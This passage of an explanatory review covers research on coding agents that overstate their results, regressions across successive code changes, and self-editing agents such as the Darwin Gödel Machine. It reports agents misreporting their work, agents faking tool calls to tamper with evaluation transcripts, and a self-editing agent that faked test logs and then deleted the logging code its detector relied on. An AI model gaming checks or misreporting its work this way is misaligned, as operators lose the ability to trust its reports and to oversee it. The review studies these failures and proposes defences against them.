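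OverclaimBench measures review work, so its rates don't apply to a repair loop. A failing test can expose an unfinished repair, but no test fails when an agent skips a file during a review. Smyth and colleagues also designed the scenarios to be demanding, because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce overclaiming. Still, an agent repairing code can also make claims that tests can't check. For example, it may report that it read every file that calls the function it repaired, and the test results will look the same whether it did or not.

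*AgentSWE* comes closer to testing repair, since its agents wrote, ran and revised code over several rounds. The study checked 61 final reports for contradictions with the commands, files and feedback from each run. A low score on hidden cases did not by itself count as a contradiction. The records contradicted 6 of 42 reports on building a new agent and 3 of 19 on improving an existing one.

All nine of these reports claimed that the work was complete, and they make up 22.5% of the 40 that did. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure, though with so small a sample the true rate could be as high as 13%. Admissions of failure therefore seem more trustworthy than claims of success.

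In one of the nine cases, Qwen3.6 described its web-research program as complete and validated, with all citations resolving. One round earlier, the feedback had shown a score of 5 out of 100 on both development cases and no matching citations. In another run, GPT-5.5 described improvements from its fourth round, but the harness had selected the third-round version because it scored higher. The same mismatch could arise in any repair loop that keeps the best program so far but uses the report written for the latest one.

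The agents that the models edited also overstated what they had done when they ran. In 13 of the 33 runs that delivered an edited agent, the agent reported outcomes that conflicted with its own logs or saved state. One agent said a change had been applied exactly once when the change had never reached the local files.

A report that matches the records doesn't guarantee good work. The records contradicted only six of the 42 reports on the newly built agents, yet those agents averaged 11.2 out of 100 on hidden cases.

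### Why the rates differ so much

The studies measure different things, as the table shows.

| Study | What it counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Severe overselling | 4,788 SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |
| Zhang | Severe overselling | 3,627 Transluce sessions | 0.1% |
| *AgentSWE* | Final reports that the run's records contradict | 61 final reports | 14.8% |
| Tang, Chen and colleagues | Inaccurate reports to which a developer objected | 16,118 episodes of correction or objection | 22.58% |
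| Yang, He and colleagues | Reports with at least one false or unsupported claim | 435 reports | 37.24% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading reports of a review | 774 incomplete reviews | 80.4% |

The rate of misleading reports can depend on which runs are counted. In OverclaimBench, agents gave misleading reports in 80.4% of incomplete reviews, but in 54.6% of all 1,140 runs. The choice of denominator can even reverse a comparison. In a second experiment, Smyth and colleagues either required six of the models to use subagents or forbade it. Misleading reports were more common with subagents among incomplete reviews (93.8% versus 80.7%) but less common among all runs (30.5% versus 46.0%), because agents with subagents left far fewer reviews incomplete. Zhao, Li and colleagues' figure of 26% for fabricated success is likewise a share of failed terminal runs only.

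Both the 1.8% and 37.24% figures come from SWE-chat and count roughly one result per session, so most of the gap between them probably comes from how serious a false report had to be to count. Zhang counted only severe cases and tuned the judge to avoid false alarms, while Yang, He and colleagues counted any claim that went beyond the records, however minor. An agent that misstated the number of items on a to-do list would count in their study but almost certainly not in Zhang's.

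Agents also have more opportunities to overclaim when the work is long and tedious, and developers are less likely to notice. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt writes that he often gives agents difficult tasks with results that are hard to check, and lets them run unsupervised for long periods. He thinks this makes overclaiming more common and more visible. Unattended repair of a large project is similar, so the rate of false reports in ordinary supervised sessions may understate the rate there.

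Finally, the judges had different evidence. A developer can object only to what they notice, while the OverclaimBench judge received an exact list of unread files. That judge gave the same verdict all eight times for 91.1% of the incomplete runs. Random variation in its judgments therefore had little effect on the overall rates, though its verdicts could still be wrong.

The chance that an operator's next repair report is false depends on the model, the task and what counts as false, so none of these percentages measures it. The best estimate comes from checking a sample of the operator's own reports.

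### Why agents overclaim

Agents may report false successes because they lose track of what they have done. A long run may fill the context, and a summary of earlier work may leave out that a check failed or was never run. Some errors fit this explanation, such as a case described by Yang, He and colleagues in which an agent pushed a fix and reported that the production service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested an older version.

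Lost context doesn't explain the OverclaimBench results well. The largest set of files would have filled only 76% of the smallest context window among the eight proprietary models, and the other sets needed 27% or less. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material, and so had little to forget, claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Tang, Chen and colleagues attributed only 4.30% of all their episodes to lost context, but they couldn't determine a cause for about half of the inaccurate reports, because the conversations often didn't contain enough evidence.

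Training may also reward confident summaries. As with test tampering, the grader can't distinguish a shortcut from real success, in this case because it is given only the final message. Smyth and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that its model o3 made false claims because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. When OpenAI later trained GPT-5, it included impossible tasks and rewarded the model for reporting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. The change may have taught models to report that a task is impossible, but not that they skipped part of a possible one.

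The direction of the errors fits this explanation. An agent that had only lost track of its work should sometimes report less than it did, but all nine contradicted reports in AgentSWE overstated what the agent had done. The evidence is still indirect, since none of these studies trained two versions of a model that differed only in how graders rewarded the summary. Users are also more likely to challenge a false success than an overly modest report, so overstated success looks more common in real sessions than it is.

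Deception is a stronger claim, because it requires the model to have contrary information and try to create a false impression. The integration-test case comes close, since the agent noted the removed test and then said the tests had been converted. Clearer evidence comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an evaluation. According to Smyth and colleagues, METR found clear signs of fake tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The agents expected the scorer to inspect the transcripts and were testing ways to tamper with them.

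Those agents were trying to beat an evaluation, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how often agents deceive during ordinary repair. Many false reports can arise without that motive. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof, it sometimes restated the faulty step correctly and then certified that every step was justified. It may have recognised a familiar argument and not checked the proof it was given.

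Training models to write confident summaries seems to best explain the general pattern, with lost context contributing to some cases and deception to a few. An honest but careless agent's log is still accurate, but a deceptive agent may try to alter its log, so the harness should record commands and outputs somewhere the agent can't write. The next section covers an agent that faked test logs while modifying its own program.

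### How to check a report

The basic method is to match each claim to a command and its output, then rerun the tests on the final code. Suppose that an agent has to repair the earlier function, which should add up the odd numbers in even positions. It adds the missing check for odd numbers, runs the three tests and sees them pass. It then searches the `src` folder for other uses of the function and finds none. Finally, it shortens the code:

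```python
def solution(lst):
    return sum(x for x in lst[1::2] if x % 2 == 1)
```

The model reports that it added the missing check, that all the tests pass, that no other code uses the function, and that the function handles negative numbers. The operator can compare these claims with the harness's log.

| Claim | What the log contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It added the missing check | The final code includes `x % 2 == 1` | Supported |
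| All the tests pass | Three passes, all before the last edit | Not established for the final code |
| No other code uses the function | A search of `src` only | Broader than the search |
| The function handles negative numbers | No run with a negative number | Unchecked |

All three tests fail when rerun because the last edit broke the function. The slice `lst[1::2]` starts at position 1, so the function now adds up numbers in odd positions. An unchecked claim can still be true, however. The condition `x % 2 == 1` correctly recognises negative odd numbers in Python, although the agent never tested this.

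A matching command isn't enough by itself. In Yang, He and colleagues' cases, agents often did real work and ran real checks, but the evidence didn't establish what they claimed. Three details are worth checking for each command:

- Whether the log contains the full output. One agent filtered the output of a code checker until only a line about 236 checked files remained, then reported "All clean." A later run found a formatting error. The harness should save the unfiltered output and the exit code, a number that usually shows whether the command succeeded.
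- Whether the command acted on the right target. Another agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done." It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was supposed to update hadn't changed.
- Whether the result belongs to the final version. The hash that a harness stores with each test result, as described earlier for outdated traces, also answers this question.

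The harness should rerun the original tests on a fresh copy of the submitted code. It should also confirm that the expected number of tests ran, because a deleted test can't fail. In the integration-test case, this check would have revealed the missing test even if all the others passed.

Software can do much of the matching. Yang, He and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into claims and compare each with the trajectory, guided by their list of error types. They compared it with the same model given a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims.

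| Method | Unfaithful claims it found | Share of its alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 86.98% | 90.93% |
| Simple request | 59.71% | 78.75% |

FaithDetector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 93.06% when averaged over faithful and unfaithful claims, compared with 80.42% for the simple request. The researchers caution that their labels may share errors with the detector. The alarms would also be less reliable for an agent that rarely overclaims. FaithDetector wrongly flagged about 2.2% of faithful claims, so if 5% of claims were unfaithful instead of about 20%, only two in three alarms would be right. An alarm therefore justifies checking the log but not automatically rejecting the repair.

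Using such a detector as a reward in training may also teach a model to write reports that evade it. Or the model could avoid false claims by writing reports too vague to help the operator. Yang, He and colleagues suggest scoring the report separately from the task and penalising excessive caution as well as overstatement.

An operator can avoid some of this work by giving the agent less to report. The harness can fill in the test results from its own records, as it can for a run that stops early. The agent then has to explain only the cause of the fault, describe the repair and list what it didn't check. That list needs its own required field, because more than a quarter of the incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench didn't mention what they had left unchecked, though they made no false claim about it. The loop should also accept an honest partial report as a valid end to a run, or the agent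 will have a reason to leave that field empty.

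## Repair over many successive changes, including to the agent's own program

A missed fault does limited damage when an agent's work ends after one repair, but an agent that keeps working builds each change on the last, so later code may come to depend on a fault that no test caught.

Suppose that the earlier function now works, and a new request says that lists may contain missing values (`None` in Python), which the function should skip. The agent removes them first:

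```python
def solution(lst):
    values = [x for x in lst if x is not None]
    return sum(x for i, x in enumerate(values) if i % 2 == 0 and x % 2 == 1)
```

The agent's new test, `solution([5, 8, 7, None]) == 12`, passes, and so do the three original tests. But removing a value from the middle of a list shifts everything after it, so the function returns 5 for `[5, None, 7]` instead of 12. For the next request, the agent writes a summary page that calls the function, and stores 5 as the expected output in the page's test. If the agent fixes the fault in a later run, that test will fail, and the agent may undo the fix in response.

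### How small risks add up

Suppose that each change leaves no lasting fault with probability 0.95, where a lasting fault is one that is still there when the agent finishes the change. If the changes are independent, the probability that fifty of them leave no lasting fault is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

The fifty changes leave 2.5 faults on average. For a 90% chance that all fifty are free of faults, each change would need a 99.8% chance of being free of faults.

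Later repairs improve these odds, but not by much unless they catch most of the faults. The chance that no faults remain rises to about 0.15 if the agent eventually repairs a quarter of them, and to 0.53 if it repairs three quarters.

Faults may also depend on one another. Suppose the agent never leaves a fault in half of all projects, which are easy, and leaves one in 10% of changes in the other half, which are hard. The average rate is still 5%, but about half of the projects now get through fifty changes without a fault, because the faults are all in the hard ones. Alternatively, one fault may make the next more likely. If the risk doubles to 10% after the first fault, the chance of having none in fifty changes stays at 0.08, but the average number rises from 2.5 to about 4.1.

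### Twenty requests in a row

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta tested agents on successive changes by turning the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each. An agent handled each request in a fresh conversation, starting from the code it had left after the previous request. It could run the project's tests, but it never learned the results of the hidden tests that checked its code after every request. Ten models attempted each chain eight times.

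The models completed about 95% of single requests when they started from the developers' own code. At that rate, 36% of 20-request chains would have no failures (0.95²⁰). On average, 39% actually had none. Another 12% failed at some point but passed every test by the end, so 51% of chains finished with all tests passing.

| Model | Passed every test at the end | Had no failure at any point | Broke a working test at some point |
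|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% |

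A constant failure rate for each model predicts its share of clean chains to within 3 percentage points. But the failures weren't independent. On the first attempt, all ten models failed on the same 44 chains, whereas independent failures would have produced fewer than one such chain. For every model, the failure rate among chains that were still clean was at least as high over the last five requests as over the first five, even though hard chains fail early and the remaining ones should be easier. The risk within a given project therefore probably grows as the agent adds behaviour that it can break.

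Across the first attempts, 8.6% of the 55,545 requests ended in a new failure. In 6.5% of requests, the agent submitted work that failed the new request's own tests, which Cuadron and Gupta call a silent miss. In 2.5%, it broke a test that had been passing, and in a few it did both. A model that reran the suspicious cases classified about 17% of all the failures as caused by tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it, so the agents' true error rate is somewhat lower.

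In 85% of the chains whose first failure included a broken test, the test came from the agent's own earlier work, typically from about three requests before. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol added three decorators (labels that attach behaviour to a function) to a library for command-line programs. Two of them could each register a command without the others. The next request was to make all three work together on one function. In its new conversation, the agent saw that the decorators came from the latest commit and concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It redesigned them, and the two could no longer register a command on their own. The visible tests still passed because they didn't cover that behaviour.

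Later work seldom repaired such damage. Only 27% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again, and most of those did so within one or two requests. An agent that doesn't notice a fault soon probably won't fix it later.

A missed request also made the next one harder. Cuadron and Gupta measured this by giving three models the same follow-up requests from two starting points and counting only failures of each follow-up's own tests.

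| Model | Failed when starting from the developers' code | Failed when starting from its own missed request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% |

The difference for Claude Fable 5 could be chance, but the other two differences are clear. When every earlier request had passed its hidden tests, models did nearly as well on their own code as on the developers' code, with differences between −3.6 and +0.8 points, so agent-written code was not in itself the problem.

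### Why a passing test run was weak evidence

Agents ran some tests before 97% of their submissions. To find out which checks were associated with success, Cuadron and Gupta sampled 300 silent misses and 300 accepted submissions from earlier runs by five models.

| What the agent did before submitting | Silent misses | Accepted submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the repository's test suite | 85.0% | 80.0% |
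| Ended on a passing test run | 78.0% | 73.0% |

Neither habit was associated with fewer misses. Both were slightly more common before a miss, but neither difference is statistically significant. Similarly, among all first-attempt submissions, 8.3% of those that followed a passing run failed, compared with 8.6% overall.

Testing may still be useful despite this. Agents usually fix what their tests reveal before they submit, so the remaining faults are mostly those their tests can't detect. Harder requests may also prompt more testing. In at least 43 of the 300 misses, the agent's own output named a test that later failed the hidden check, and the last result it reported for that test was a failure. A harness could catch these cases by refusing a submission while a test that used to pass is failing.

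An outside check helped more in another experiment, in which the harness notified the agent each time verification failed and allowed one repair. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, and a request that followed a successful repair was no more likely to fail than one made on verified code. But the extra edits increased the share of chains with a broken test by 3 to 9 points. The notification was automatic but relied on tests that people had written.

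For GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, repeating the bare message for up to eight rounds raised the share of misses repaired from 30% to between 54% and 59%. Naming the failing tests once worked about as well as three rounds of the bare message.

Review by a second model was a poor substitute for the tests. The ten models reviewed finished implementations, half of which were wrong, and judged them correctly only 53% of the time. Some accepted most of the wrong code, while others rejected about half of the correct code.

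An unattended loop should keep the tests from every earlier request, run them after each change, and fix any failures before starting the next request. Leaving repairs until the end is riskier because several later changes may depend on the fault by then.

### Benchmarks based on months of project history

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers longer stretches of development. In each of its 100 tasks, two agents start from an old version of a Python project and work toward a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits ahead. One agent, the architect, reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements. The other, the programmer, changes the code. The harness then runs the tests, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times.

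SWE-CI tested 20 models and counted the tasks in which each model never broke a passing test. Most models managed this in under 25% of tasks, and only two, both Claude Opus models, exceeded 50%. In BOBA, 57% to 77% of chains avoided breaking a working test. Part of the gap must come from SWE-CI's rule that the programmer may not run any tests, which removes a check that coding agents normally use. SWE-CI also used older models, and its changes may be larger.

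The evidence that regressions become more frequent over time is weak. The regression rate rose with the number of iterations for 12 of the 20 models, but if each model's rate were equally likely to rise or fall, 12 or more would rise about a quarter of the time.

SWE-CI's main score gives more weight to later versions of the code:

e = Σ γⁱ a(cᵢ) / Σ γⁱ

Here cᵢ is the code after iteration i, and a(cᵢ) measures progress. It is 1 when the code passes as many tests as the target version, 0 when it passes as many as at the start, and −1 when it passes none. The constant γ sets the extra weight on later iterations. Suppose one agent scores 0.6 and then 0.2, while another scores 0.2 and then 0.6. With γ = 1 both get 0.4, but with γ = 2 the first gets 0.33 and the second 0.47. As γ increased, models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and MiniMax fell in the ranking, while Kimi, GLM and Qwen models rose.

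On the tasks they solved, all 20 models also wrote code that scored worse than the developers' code on a standard maintainability index, which penalises complexity. This seems to conflict with BOBA's finding that verified agent code is nearly as good a base for further work. BOBA's test is more direct, because it measures whether the next request succeeds. But its chains have only 20 requests, and the harm from complexity might take longer to appear.

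Ordinary benchmarks reveal little about regressions. SWE-bench runs tests for them, but its leaderboards don't show the results separately, as *TDAD* (2026) points out. The same paper cites a study of 33,000 pull requests by coding agents, in which regressions and failed automated checks were among the most common reasons for rejection.

### An agent that rewrites itself

A coding agent is a program, so one that can edit a repository can also edit its own code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this repeatedly. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. The newer system uses a benchmark score instead of a proof.

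It starts with a simple agent that has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. An outer program then repeats these steps:

1. Pick an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few working descendants.
2. Have that agent study the logs of its own benchmark attempts and propose a new feature.
3. Have it write the feature into its own code, which creates a new version.
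4. Test the new version on ten tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more.
5. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score has fallen. Discard it otherwise.

The agent can't change the outer program, and the underlying model stays the same. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified tasks and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. One useful change was an editing tool that replaced an exact piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file, as the original tool did.

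The gain on SWE-bench is probably somewhat overstated, because the agent was tested on tasks that had guided the search. On Polyglot, the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full set. However, the agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, so many of its changes helped on tasks outside its search.

Keeping old versions helped the system improve. When it always modified the latest version that could still edit code, it made very little progress on SWE-bench, because a poor change made the next improvement harder. The best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored lower than their parents.

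These results concern improvement more than repair. If a new version couldn't edit code, the outer program discarded it and continued from another version, so the experiment doesn't show that a broken agent can repair itself.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes other self-editing systems, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its whole line of descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools during a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent, which preceded the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the newer Hyperagents can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. This makes them more flexible, but it also means a bad edit can damage that procedure.

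### The faked test logs

The Darwin Gödel Machine also produced false test results. In one Django task, the model wrote a command to run the tests and output showing six passes, all as ordinary text, without calling the tool that would have run them. Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, explains in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the fake log became part of the agent's context, so the agent then treated its changes as tested.

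Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried to have the system fix this fault in itself. The harness put markers around real tool results, and a detector searched the model's own text for those markers, which would show that the model was imitating a tool. New versions scored higher for avoiding such imitations and for using real tools, up to a maximum of 2.

One version scored 1.67 with changes that partly solved the problem. Another scored 2.0 after only two modifications, because it had removed the code that logged the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model could still invent tool results, but the detector could no longer find them. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agent, and they report that such cheating was more frequent when the code was visible. They discovered the removal because the archive recorded every change.

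An agent that can edit its own program can disable a check without touching the test files if the check depends on logging code in that program. To prevent this, the agent must be unable to change either the record of its commands and outputs or the code that writes that record.

### Recovering from a bad edit to the agent's own program

A bad edit to an agent's own program, unlike one to ordinary software, can leave the agent unable to repair the mistake. If the edit breaks the agent's editing tool, the agent may still be able to restore the file through the command line. But if the edit breaks the code that calls the model, the agent can't do anything, including ask for help.

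Even a small risk that an agent disables itself by editing its own program is serious over many edits. If 1% of self-edits disable the agent and nothing restarts it, the chance that it is still running after 100 edits is about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). If a separate program can restore the previous version, each failure means losing one edit and some time.

That program, often called a supervisor, needs to be small, and the agent must not be able to change it. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

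1. Save the working version, together with its settings and the list of libraries it uses.
2. Let the agent edit a copy while the working version stays in place.
3. Start the copy in isolation and have it complete a few known tasks, such as repairing a small file and running its tests.
4. Switch to the copy if it passes, but keep the old version.
5. Return to the old version if the new one crashes, or if it fails to complete a known task within a set time.

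The Darwin Gödel Machine does much of this with its archive and its first ten test tasks. The last step needs a time limit because an agent can keep running without achieving anything.

Some bad edits will pass the trial. A new version might handle small files well but lose track of long tasks, or become slightly worse at finding faults. The supervisor should keep several old versions and repeat a larger set of tests from time to time. It should also back up the agent's stored data, since an old version may not be able to read files that a newer one has converted. Restoring an old version can't fix a fault outside the program, such as an expired password, which needs outside help.

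### Months without an operator

No published study appears to have measured how long an agent can keep its own program working without an operator. Existing experiments each cover part of the problem. SWE-CI's tasks span an average of 233 days of project history, but the agents work through them in at most 20 iterations. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran on SWE-bench for about two weeks, but under human supervision and with a fixed outer program. Lee's system ran for 126 days, but it repaired browser tests rather than its own program. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) comes closer to the length needed, tracking the quality of one coding agent's harness across 35 successive releases, but the harness is a normal software project and doesn't maintain itself.

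Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improvement and found few systems that validate and apply their own changes without human review. They also note that outsiders see only what AI companies choose to publish, so companies may have run longer trials privately.

A useful trial would leave agents running while the libraries and services they depend on change, and record every fault, self-repair, rollback and human intervention. It would also need a control group of agents with the same supervisor but no permission to edit themselves. Without that comparison, a long uninterrupted run might only show that the supervisor could reliably restart an old version.
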